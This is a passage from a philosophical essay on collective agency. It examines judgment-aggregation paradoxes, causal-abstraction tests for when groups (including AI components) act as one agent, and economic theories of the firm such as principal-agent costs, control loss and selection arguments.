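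Spiegel thinks that this practice is unjust and may not work. Her example is the US consumer-protection authority, which fined Facebook around five billion dollars for privacy violations, mainly in connection with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The fine was imposed on the company, but the harm may fall on an employee who loses her job when profits fall or an investor who knew nothing, while those who made the decisions may escape. List and Pettit answer that a penalty on the group gives its members a reason to challenge their leaders and change the structure that allowed the wrong. Who is right depends on how boards and employees respond to large fines, and neither side supplies evidence on this.

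The outcome would not tell us whether Facebook is an agent. List warns against the same inference about responsibility, arguing that we can't conclude a thing is responsible just because it would be convenient to have something to hold responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage with nobody to blame for it, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

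## Whether many members' decisions can form one consistent set of goals

Most large organisations get their goals by combining the opinions of several people. Directors vote, ministers bargain in cabinet, and committees report to other committees. The result can be inconsistent for ordinary reasons, such as haste or office politics, but also for a logical reason that applies even when every member is sensible and votes honestly. List and Pettit (2002) proved a theorem about this logical problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, and List's indispensability argument relies on it.

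### Three directors and a plant

Suppose a company's three directors, A, B and C, have to decide whether the company's emissions must fall, whether that would require closing its polluting plant, and whether to close the plant. A thinks that emissions must fall and that this requires closing the plant, so A votes to close it. B agrees that emissions must fall but believes new filters would be enough, so B votes to keep the plant open. C thinks that only closure would bring emissions down but doesn't see why they should fall, so C also votes to keep it open.

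| | Emissions must fall | If so, the plant must close | The plant must close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board decides, by two votes to one each time, that emissions must fall, that the plant must close if emissions must fall, and that the plant need not close. Someone who treated the company as an agent and predicted its behaviour from the first two votes would wrongly expect it to close the plant.

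This happens because the two majorities consist of different people. A and B form the majority for cutting emissions, while A and C form the majority that thinks cutting them means closure. Only A belongs to both majorities, and B and C outvote A on closure.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Under contract law, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Of three judges, one may find a valid contract but no breach, another a breach but no valid contract, and the third both. The defendant then wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote separately on the contract and the breach and let those results decide the verdict. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general version the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any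 group that tries to give reasons for its decisions.

In a more extreme case from the same paper, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

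The board's questions allow four consistent positions, those of A, B and C and that of somebody who would close the plant although emissions needn't fall. If three directors each picked one of the four at random, they would contradict themselves as a board in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 per cent. Real directors don't pick at random, and people who discuss a matter often end up agreeing, so this is only a rough indication that the problem would arise occasionally. A board with more questions to decide has more chances to contradict itself.

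### Preferences that go round in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found a similar difficulty with preferences in the eighteenth century. Suppose the same board gives up on principles and ranks three plans for the plant: close it, refit it with filters, or sell it.

- A prefers closing to refitting, and refitting to selling, since a sale would only hand the emissions to somebody else.
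- B prefers refitting to selling, and selling to closing.
- C prefers selling to closing, and closing to refitting, since C regards money spent on filters as wasted.

A and C prefer closing to refitting, A and B prefer refitting to selling, and B and C prefer selling to closing. The board therefore ranks closing above refitting, refitting above selling, and selling above closing, which is a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever plan the board adopts, a majority would prefer another.

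A goal should at least tell an agent which of the available outcomes to pursue, and this board's votes don't do that. The board could sign a contract for the refit, pay a penalty to switch to closure, pay again to switch to a sale, and pay once more to return to the refit, with a majority in favour each time. It could avoid this cycle by voting on two plans and then putting the winner against the third, but the plan introduced last would always win. A chair who wanted to sell would start with closure against refitting. An outside observer might conclude that the company wanted to sell the plant, although the order of the votes had decided the outcome. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle arises in 12 of 216 cases, or about 5.6 per cent.

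A choice between two options causes no such trouble. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only procedure for such choices that meets a short list of attractive conditions. The difficulties start when there is a third option, or when logic links one question to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown in the mid-twentieth century that, with three or more options, every method of combining rankings that meets a few modest conditions sometimes fails to produce a consistent ranking, unless it copies one person's ranking. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) start from May's result to compare their own theorem with older ones, and they treat their theorem as a relative of Arrow's that concerns judgments instead of preferences.

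### The theorem

A *judgment* here is a yes or no, with no degrees of confidence. List and Pettit assume that every member's set of judgments is rational, and they ask for a procedure that turns any collection of such sets into an equally rational set for the group. A rational set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. It is complete if it includes either the proposition or its negation for every proposition on the agenda, consistent if it never includes both, and deductively closed if it includes every proposition on the agenda that the set implies. The board's majority opinions are consistent in this sense, because they never include both a claim and its negation, but they are not deductively closed, because the board does not accept what its premises imply.

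The procedure itself has to meet three further conditions.

- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of individually rational opinions.
- *Anonymity*: it gives the same result if any two members swap opinions, so that nobody's vote has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

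The theorem is that no procedure satisfies all of these conditions if the group has two or more members and its agenda contains at least two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

The proof uses two propositions, P ("emissions must fall") and Q ("closing the plant is the only way to cut them"). Q replaces the board's "if" with a plain claim to keep the logic simple. A accepts P and Q, and therefore "P and Q". B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q, so both accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that the same number must produce the same verdict on every proposition. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three.

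If the group accepts all three propositions (P, Q and "not both"), it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply "P and Q". If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which it has also rejected. Either way the group is irrational. For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, which keeps the three counts equal. For groups with an even number, they choose opinions so that "P and Q" has exactly as many supporters as its negation, and the group must then accept both or neither.

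The same problem arises under rules other than majority voting, including those that require two-thirds support or unanimity, and even one that adopts whatever a minority thinks. Real people are less logical than the theorem assumes, but this does not remove the problem, because a procedure that fails with consistent opinions will also fail with inconsistent ones.

List and Pettit regard systematicity as the most debatable of their conditions. A board might well think that a general principle calls for a different voting rule than a decision about one plant. Later theorems assume a much weaker form of systematicity and still reach impossibility results, so the difficulty does not come only from the strong version.

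### Ways out, and what they cost

Groups do reach consistent positions, so they must be relaxing some requirement. List and Pettit consider six strategies, each relaxing a different one. They quickly dismiss two of these. A group that accepts contradictions, or that accepts premises but won't draw the conclusion, has no guidance on how to act. Organisations actually use the other four.

One option is to decide the premises first. The board votes on whether emissions must fall and whether that means closure, and those two results settle what happens to the plant. The board's position is then consistent, but it closes the plant against the wishes of B and C. In the workers' case, the same rule would impose a pay sacrifice that nobody wants. Somebody must also decide which claims count as premises, and people disagree about that. A director who is certain that the plant must stay open will reason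 backwards and conclude that, if emissions must fall, there has to be some other way to cut them.

Groups often settle the matter by accident, through the order in which questions come up. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it wants to honour its earlier promises, it may no longer have a free choice. Applied to the board, with each decision binding the later ones, this gives a neat result:

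| Order of votes | What the board ends up holding | Whose opinions these are |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions, then the "if", then closure | Emissions must fall, this means closure, the plant closes | A's |
| Emissions, then closure, then the "if" | Emissions must fall, this does not mean closure, the plant stays | B's |
| Closure, then the "if", then emissions | The plant stays, cutting emissions would mean closure, emissions need not fall | C's |

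In every row, the board votes honestly and ends up consistent, but its earlier answers settle the final question without a real vote. Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore make the company adopt any one director's opinions. The company's goals will then be coherent, but they may depend more on the order of the questions than on anyone's considered judgement.

Another strategy is to let one person decide. If a company's opinions are those of its chief executive, the company is consistent whenever the chief executive is. But it then ignores what everyone else knows, and its goals may change when it gets a new chief executive. Such a company has trouble passing the previous section's test of surviving a change of internals, for the same reason as the plumber's one-woman firm. List and Pettit think that a milder version is common. The directors of a corporation have an implicit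 authority to keep it from contradicting itself, whatever the members think, and the shareholders can revolt if the directors abuse that authority.

Large firms mostly delegate different questions to different people, which can recreate the contradiction. Suppose the board puts A in charge of environmental policy, C in charge of engineering assessments, and B in charge of plants. A announces that emissions must fall, C reports that this means closing the plant, and B keeps it open. The company now holds the same inconsistent set of opinions that the majority held, even though no vote has taken place. Delegation removes the problem only if some person or body has authority over all the linked questions, or at least notices when the answers conflict.

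A group can also avoid contradicting itself by adopting only positions that have overwhelming support. List showed that if there are *k* linked propositions, counting each with its negation as one, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Fewer than one in *k* members oppose each adopted position, so the opponents of all the positions together can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore agrees with every adopted position, and that member is consistent. With three propositions the majority must be more than two-thirds, which on a board of three means unanimity, and our board would adopt no position at all. With ten it must be more than 90 per cent. List and Pettit say that in most situations a group like this would be in "a state of suspended animation". Hobbes had the same worry about assemblies whose members each hold a veto.

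The remaining strategy is to hope that the members' opinions fit a pattern under which majority voting gives consistent results. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified one such pattern, which he calls unidimensional alignment. It must be possible to line the members up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side and all those who reject it on the other. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is on the majority side of every vote, so the group's opinions are the same as that person's and are therefore consistent. No arrangement of A, B and C in a line has this property. Discussion might produce such an alignment, but List and Pettit mention doubts about whether deliberation makes opinions converge, and a group can't rely on it.

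### What a consistent group must do to its members' opinions

List and Pettit take these trade-offs as evidence that some groups are agents in their own right. A group that stays rational whatever its members think, and responsive to all of them, must sometimes hold views that most of them reject. The theorem shows that this happens even in well-run groups with honest members, so the hospital that closes a ward against the wishes of its staff need not be badly run.

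Two companies could have boards with the same opinions as A, B and C. One votes on the premises first and closes the plant, while the other votes directly on closure and keeps the plant open. Since the two boards have the same opinions on everything on the agenda, those opinions alone can't explain the different outcomes. The explanation must include how each company combines them.

*Group agency and supervenience*, another paper by List and Pettit, states the point more carefully. In general, a rational group's view on one proposition can't be determined by its members' views on that proposition alone. It has to depend on their views on many propositions taken together, which makes the dependence "setwise". We can work out what the company will do if we know the rule for combining the three directors' views and everything they think, but not if we know only that two of them want to keep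 the plant open.

An individualist such as Spiegel could object that the last sentence explains what the company holds by describing three directors and a rule they follow. The theorem doesn't count against an individualism that takes the rules into account. It strengthens the case for treating the group as an agent mainly when an outsider can't find out all the directors' opinions and rules, as is true of most large firms, or when many different boards would reach the same conclusion.

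Tactical voting is a bigger problem for List and Pettit's argument. Suppose that the board decides its premises first and that B knows this. B believes that emissions must fall but cares most about keeping the plant open, so B votes against cutting emissions. The proposal to cut them fails, and the company keeps the plant and officially holds that emissions need not fall, although two of its three directors believe that they must. The company is consistent and holds a view that most members think is false, as the theory of group agents predicts. But this happened because B voted tactically, which we can discover only by looking at B. If members always voted this way, the group's views would follow the members' priorities under any rule, and the rule would explain very little.

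How often members misreport their views to get the outcome they want depends on what they know about one another's votes and whether they must defend their own. A judge who has to publish reasons will find it harder to deny that an obviously valid contract was valid. A board member who has to say in the minutes that emissions don't matter may face consequences later. The case for group agents is therefore stronger for groups that must give public reasons, such as courts, than for boards that vote in private.

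The theorem also doesn't settle whether any particular organisation is consistent. It shows what a group must give up to have a rational set of views, and many groups don't make that sacrifice. A party can promise lower taxes, more spending and less borrowing for years, and suffer no harm until someone has to write a budget. The same party might still be quite coherent about which seats it wants to win. An organisation's unity can therefore vary from one subject to another, and a measure of it that didn't require access to everyone's opinions would be useful.

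### When one agent is a good summary of many

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a test that could serve as such a measure. The paper is about when several simple AI systems might unintentionally combine into an agent with goals that none of them has, but its definition applies to any group. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the test is based only on behaviour. Its main addition is that predictions based on the group's supposed goals must stay correct when someone interferes with the group.

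The test uses *causal models*. A causal model lists some variables and how each depends on the others, so we can work out what would happen if someone directly changed one of them. Such a change is called an *intervention*. The test has four steps.

1. Describe the group in detail, with every member as a separate decision-maker who has a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the member wants it.
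2. Describe it again more simply, with a single decision-maker in place of the many.
3. Write a dictionary that translates the detailed variables, and interventions on them, into the simple ones.
4. Compare two routes for every intervention in the dictionary: intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

If both routes always give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the simple model is a faithful summary, called a *causal abstraction*. If the single decision-maker in that model is also an agent, the group counts as a collective agent.

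The interventions matter because past behaviour alone fits too many explanations. A brewery that has raised its prices every spring for ten years may be seeking profit or following a habit. The two explanations predict different behaviour if its costs halve or a rival opens next door.

In this framework, an agent is anything that responds rationally to some utility function in every situation the model allows. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take responding rationally to mean *best response*, which is choosing the policy with the highest expected utility while everything else stays the same. By this definition alone, everything is an agent. Even a rock maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Calling the rock an agent is true but doesn't help predict anything, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two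 situations.

A thermostat does not qualify by that standard, because its policy does not depend on what the policy achieves. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch it on below twenty degrees and make the room colder. The person who installed it would change the setting, and a company whose product started losing money would presumably change something too.

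### Different goals, one agent

Their main example is an *actor–critic* system, a common machine learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. Neither part has reward as its goal, but the system as a whole appears to pursue it.

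Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two actions and two states of the world, the actor and critic together do count as one agent whose goal is reward. Suppose state 1 brings a reward with probability 0.9 and state 0 with probability 0.1, and action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and action 0 with probability 0.2. An accurate critic rates action 1 at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and action 0 at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the actor picks action 1, as a single reward-seeking agent would. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the ratings become 0.34 and 0.74, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 0. The actor and critic count as one agent because this match holds for every setting of the probabilities.

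This settled a small question left open in 2023, when Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested that the pair could be viewed as a single agent but gave no argument for it. A standard analysis of each part separately suggests that neither has any incentive to influence the state of the world, since only the combination has that incentive.

A company can have a similar structure. Suppose a sales department's bonus depends on the forecasts of an analysis department, and the analysts' bonus depends only on forecasting accurately. Nobody in either department is paid for sales, but the company would still act to increase sales as long as the analysts were accurate and the salespeople followed the forecasts. Here the members' goals need not add up to the company's goal in any obvious way, as long as the arrangement connects them properly.

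Members who share the same goal can also fail to form a collective agent. In another of their examples, two agents have the same utility function. Each chooses 0 or 1, and both get 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there indefinitely. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both, so under best response the pair is not a collective agent. It becomes one if each reasons as a "first mover", choosing on the assumption that the other will adapt. Two divisions of a firm that both want it to prosper are stuck in the same way as the pair choosing 0 if each keeps an obsolete computer system because the other does.

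So shared goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for unity on this test. That seems right to me as a description of organisations, and it counts against trying to establish a company's unity by surveying its staff about the mission statement.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every part of it has a fixed policy, one that stays the same however the rest of the world changes. The proof assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction, meaning that every intervention on it corresponds to some real intervention on the parts, and that the dictionary loses no information about the inputs on which the group acts. Under these assumptions, if none of the parts ever changes its policy, the group's policy can't change either. On this view, wiring together a thousand thermostats doesn't produce a non-trivial agent. By the same reasoning, an office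 in which everybody follows a manual, whatever the consequences, can be an agent only if somebody or something revises the manual when it stops working. The result gives only a sufficient condition for ruling out agency, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave a theory of when agency does emerge to future work.

### Five countries vote on pollution

To test the idea on a less tidy case, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total of all five. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, though less and less as it rises, and are harmed by the total. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen.

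The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with a utility of the form *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. A country's best choice is *q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*, so it pollutes less as the world total rises. This choice depends only on the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B*, so a country's behaviour can reveal at most these ratios, not the individual values of *A*, *B* and *D*.

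The interventions reduced citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, by amounts that varied from person to person. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict changes in five countries' goals from changes in 1,000 citizens, then tested it on 500 other interventions. They compared its predictions with a crude baseline, which assumed that each country would keep polluting as it had before the intervention.

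The experiment compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, side payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under random dictatorship, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors are averaged over the test interventions and summed across the five countries.

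| Way of voting | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The last column is a first attempt to measure how closely a group acts as one agent. The same citizens act very nearly as one agent when they vote by the median rule, but when the country picks its dictators by lot, treating it as one agent is worse than useless.

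The percentages need careful interpretation, though. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, adding up the citizens' utilities gives an expression of exactly the same form as the country's, so the one-agent model is known to be perfect and the missing 5 per cent comes from the neural network. The network probably also causes some of the error under median voting. Under the random dictator, much of the error must come from the lottery, since no model that gives a single answer can predict a draw. Each dictator is a perfectly coherent agent, so the country is incoherent only from one draw to the next. Even when one estimated quantity was replaced with the citizens' average to give the model a better chance in this case, it still lost to the baseline.

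The simulation also leaves out the difficulty this section began with. Given what the other countries do, each citizen has one favourite level of pollution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Majority voting works well when opinions vary along a single dimension like this, and the simulation has no linked propositions or cycles. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism. The high score for median voting shows that voting can produce something very like a single agent in an easy case. We would learn more about companies from a test on boards like that of A, B and C, which decide several connected questions.

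### Running the test on a real firm

The simulation had 1,500 interventions, each with a known result. Nobody can interfere with a real firm 1,500 times while keeping everything else the same, so a researcher would have to use changes that happen anyway, such as new taxes, jumps in oil prices, the sudden death of a chief executive, or a competitor's bankruptcy, and would probably have to pool data from many firms. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the detailed model can be a black box as long as its outputs can be observed, so the researcher wouldn't need to know what every employee wants. But, as with Pettit's robot, the changes would need to affect the inside of the firm as well as its surroundings.

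The researcher would also have to specify the firm's supposed goal before looking at the results, because a freely chosen utility function can fit almost any history, and a constant function fits all of them. A proposal such as "maximise profit over five years" is more informative because it can fail. The researcher would also have to decide how rational to expect the firm to be. Companies rarely find the best response, so the test would need a looser standard, such as coming within some margin of the best available profit. The framework allows this, but Jørgensen and colleagues leave the user to choose the standard and the size of error that still counts as a good summary, because they think the right choice depends on the purpose.

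Someone also has to decide who belongs to the firm. If a car maker's suppliers change their plans whenever it does, the best predictions may come from treating the car maker and its suppliers as one agent and leaving out a subsidiary that acts independently. The models describe settled states in which nobody wants to change course, so they don't capture a group that keeps changing course. Jørgensen and colleagues say their models miss the cycles that AI systems can fall into when learning together, and a board caught in Condorcet's circle would be a human example.

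Beating the assumption that nothing will change is also a low standard, and any firm that responds to prices would probably meet it. A more demanding test would compare the one-agent model with a model of two or three agents, such as shareholders who want profit and managers who want growth and job security. If the model with several agents predicts better by enough to justify its extra complexity, then the firm counts as several agents on this test.

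## Whether firms and states pursue the goals ascribed to them

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, ascribe the usual goals to organisations: a business makes a product to earn profits, a university advances research and education, and a government pursues the safety and well-being of its citizens. They count an organisation as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. These descriptions are plainly useful, but they could still be wrong in important ways.

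A firm maximises profit only if it does whatever, of all its options, makes the most money over some period. A firm that aims for a decent profit and stops looking for better options once it has one is pursuing a different goal, though both firms would describe themselves in the same words. Stross's comparison with the paperclip machine depends on firms being maximisers, because a machine designed to make only a decent number of paperclips would stop before using up most of the solar system.

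### Spending other people's money

The obvious alternative to treating a firm as one agent is to treat its owners and managers as wanting different things. Adam Smith doubted in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies would watch over other people's money as vigilantly as partners watch over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) quotes his remark at the start and develops it into a theory.

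Their subject is the *principal–agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests and not their own. You are the principal and they are the agent. (This is "agent" as in "estate agent", a different sense from the one in the rest of the argument.)

Suppose a manager owns 5 per cent of a company and can spend $100 of its money on a better hotel room, which is worth $60 to him. He takes the room because his shares bear only $5 of the expense. A sole owner would bear the whole $100 and take the cheaper room. In Jensen and Meckling's own example, even a manager who still owns 95 per cent of the firm will spend its money on himself until another dollar of it gives him only as much satisfaction as 95 cents of his own.

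The perks listed in Jensen and Meckling's "Theory of the Firm" include thick carpets, a larger computer than the work requires, and supplies bought from friends. Jensen and Meckling think the conflict over effort is probably more important. As a manager's share of the company falls, he has less reason to look for profitable new ventures, which are a lot of trouble and may force him to learn about a new technology.

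They divide the resulting *agency costs* into three parts:

- monitoring, which is what the principal spends on audits, budget limits and incentive pay;
- bonding, which is what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour;
- the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not the ones that would serve the principal best.

Jensen and Meckling prove that outside shareholders need not lose when a manager spends company money on himself. Imagine a sole owner whose company is worth $1 million and who wants to sell 40 per cent of it. Buyers foresee that he will then spend an extra $100,000 of the company's money on himself, so they value the company at $900,000 and pay him $360,000. His remaining 60 per cent is worth $540,000, which leaves him with $900,000 in all, so he bears the whole loss. If the perks are worth $70,000 to him, he is $30,000 worse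 off, and he will sell only if he has a good enough use for the cash.

The buyers paid a fair price, the owner wanted the money, and nobody in this story made a mistake or cheated anyone, but the company will still be worth less than it could be. Jensen and Meckling say that this holds whether the firm faces stiff competition or none. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) traces Jensen's work to the idea that people in an organisation pursue their own objectives, and that the cost of the resulting conflicts depends partly on the form of the organisation.

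The same conflict can also keep a company from doing things that might profit its shareholders. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a company having a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company would benefit, but the people who arranged the murder would bear the legal risk. In more ordinary cases, an executive may pass up a gain for the company for fear of personal liability.

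### Is the firm more like a wheat market?

Jensen and Meckling consider it an error to think of a firm as a person with intentions. They describe the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and its behaviour as the outcome of a complicated balance among those individuals' conflicting aims. They compare it to the wheat market, which nobody thinks of as having intentions. They also count universities, hospitals, cities and the US federal government as legal fictions of this kind.

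This is awkward for List, who cites the economic theory of the firm as a science that treats companies as single agents. Jensen and Meckling argue, in effect, that economists hardly had such a theory. What they called the theory of the firm was a theory of markets, which treated each firm as a black box and assumed that it maximised profit. If so, the theory's success in explaining prices is rather weak evidence about what happens inside firms.

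But the comparison with the wheat market goes too far. When a firm misses its budget, somebody notices, and the board may replace a manager, cut a product or borrow money to try something else. Jensen and Meckling list these monitoring activities themselves. They move the firm back towards its target, and neither the wheat market nor the bond market has anything comparable. Conflicting parts can together pursue a goal if some of them have the job of checking on it.

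In *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, Gindis (2020) interprets the definition as a response to American politics in the early 1970s and traces how Jensen and Meckling used it later that decade in the public debate about regulating corporations. This history may help explain why they insist that asking whether a firm has social responsibilities is misleading, but it is not evidence for or against their claim.

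### Fifty-nine per cent of an intention

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that a large firm would drift from its purposes even if everyone in it shared the chief executive's goals exactly, because instructions and information change as they pass from one level to the next. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed a text or a picture along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl in turn, and it ended up as a recognisable cat.

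Williamson used the term *control loss* for the part of a superior's intentions that subordinates do not carry out. Small losses at each level compound, so they become large in an organisation with many levels. If 90 per cent of an intention survives each level, 81 per cent remains after two levels and 59 per cent after five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Williamson used this to explain why firms do not grow for ever. The illustration below assumes that each manager has ten subordinates, each worker costs one unit of wages, and each worker's output sells for 1.5 units if it fully serves the firm's aims. It also leaves out managers' wages, which makes large firms look more profitable than they would be.

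| Levels the intention passes through | Workers | Share of the intention that arrives | Profit, in workers' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 21.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 93.5 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | −158.5 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | −11,426.5 |

With these numbers, the firm should stop growing at 1,000 workers. Real firms grow much larger, so either less is lost at each level than the illustration assumes or firms have ways around the loss. For example, a chief executive can visit the factory or read the sales figures without going through five layers of managers.

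*Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* tests this on 215 departments, using 2,363 questionnaires. It distinguishes output control, which means judging people by their results, from behaviour control, which means directing how they work. Output control passed through three levels with fairly little loss, while behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. Questionnaires measure what people report about control, which isn't quite what Williamson meant by an intention, but the sharp contrast suggests that an organisation can be fairly unified in pursuing a numerical target while having little unity on goals that are hard to measure.

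An organization can also communicate a target accurately without conveying the intention behind it. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set its branch staff demanding targets for selling more accounts to existing customers. To meet them, employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle the federal investigations. Korinek and Balwit distinguish working out what goal to set from conveying it and acting on it. The bank's trouble began when it chose the goal, since its managers wanted profitable customers but set targets for the number of accounts.

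### A truce between departments

Richard Cyert and James March offered a different picture in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They belonged to the Carnegie School, a group in Pittsburgh that studied how people in organisations actually make decisions. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, credits its members with helping to found the modern study of bounded rationality, the limits on what people can know and work out. Williamson's dissertation, on managers' freedom to do as they like, came out of the project that produced Cyert and March's book.

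Cyert and March describe a firm as a coalition that includes managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who set its goals by bargaining. The sales department wants low prices and a large stock of every model. The production department wants to make one model for months at a time, and the finance department objects to large stocks because they tie up money. The parties agree on minimum levels for production, stock, sales, market share and profit without settling which department's aims matter most.

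Cyert and March called this *quasi-resolution of conflict*. One way the firm contains conflict is by attending to its goals one at a time. It attends to production when stocks run low and to finance when costs rise, and it may never compare the two demands. The board in the earlier voting examples contradicted itself because it considered all of its questions together. A coalition can avoid contradicting itself openly by considering its questions separately, but the firm's later acts may then undo its earlier ones.

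Firms also reduce conflict among their members by giving them more than it takes to keep them in the coalition. Cyert and March called this excess *slack*, and it includes generous budgets, spare staff and tolerance of late deliveries. Firms build up slack in good years and cut it in bad years to save money.

One study tested a model of a department store's pricing. The model set prices by the buyers' rules of thumb, such as a standard mark-up on cost rounded to a customary price ending, with no profit-maximising calculation. It predicted about 95 per cent of a sample of nearly 200 prices to the exact cent. When goods failed to sell, the store followed other set rules to mark them down.

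Jensen and Meckling would deny that rules of thumb are evidence against maximising. They thought Herbert Simon, the Carnegie School's leading figure, had been misread, and that a person who settles for "good enough" is maximising once we include the cost of finding and working out something better. That could be true of many mark-up rules, since nobody would commission a demand study for each pair of gloves. But a maximiser with costly information looks for improvements whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of looking, in good years as well as bad, while the kind of firm Cyert and March describe looks when some figure falls below an acceptable minimum. Savings that companies discover only in a recession, but could have found cheaply before it, are therefore evidence for Cyert and March.

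### Competition as a substitute for motive

Economists have a reply that does not depend on managers' motives. In 1950 Armen Alchian asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Later, the only cars still moving are on that road. An observer might credit the drivers with foresight they did not have. Alchian thought markets work similarly. Profitable firms survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and firms that make losses disappear.

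In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, whether or not firms try to. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which lie roughly where they would if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as it could. A botanist can predict the leaves' positions on that assumption without supposing that leaves try to do anything. Similarly, Friedman argued, a business may run on habit or luck, but if its behaviour were far from profit-maximising, it would probably not stay in business for long.

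Kuipers assumes a version of this argument when he says that Darwinian evolution leaves corporations focused on wealth. But if competition alone explained why firms act profitably, the surviving firms would need only profitable habits, not profit as a goal. The difference would appear only when conditions changed. A brewery that raises its prices every spring out of habit, for example, might keep doing so after it stopped being profitable. Friedman's comparison of firms to leaves, which are not agents, therefore cannot show that companies are agents pursuing goals.

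Alchian's claim differs somewhat from Friedman's. In Alchian's version, a firm only has to make some profit and do about as well as its rivals to survive. If every large company has managers who spend other people's money, each can survive despite its agency costs. Jensen and Meckling make this point about competition between firms that all have outside shareholders.

The economist Sidney Winter, who later developed an evolutionary theory of the firm with Richard Nelson, spent much of the 1960s and 1970s asking what conditions the selection argument needs in order to work. First, firms must have stable habits. If a firm did well this year by chance, we can't infer from its survival what it will do next year, so competition has nothing to select. Profitable firms must also expand, since a well-run family firm that is content with one factory takes no business from the badly run firm across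 town. Competition can only favour habits that some firm already has, and the most profitable one may not have occurred to anybody. Finally, the ranking of habits by profitability must stay the same long enough for selection to finish, since a habit that wins when oil is cheap may lose when it is expensive.

If maximising firms have a tenth of a market and grow by 6 per cent a year, while the others grow by 4 per cent, the maximisers will take about 230 years to reach nine-tenths of the market. A bigger gap in growth would shorten this, but few industries have kept the same products and prices for even fifty years.

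### How much money firms leave on the table

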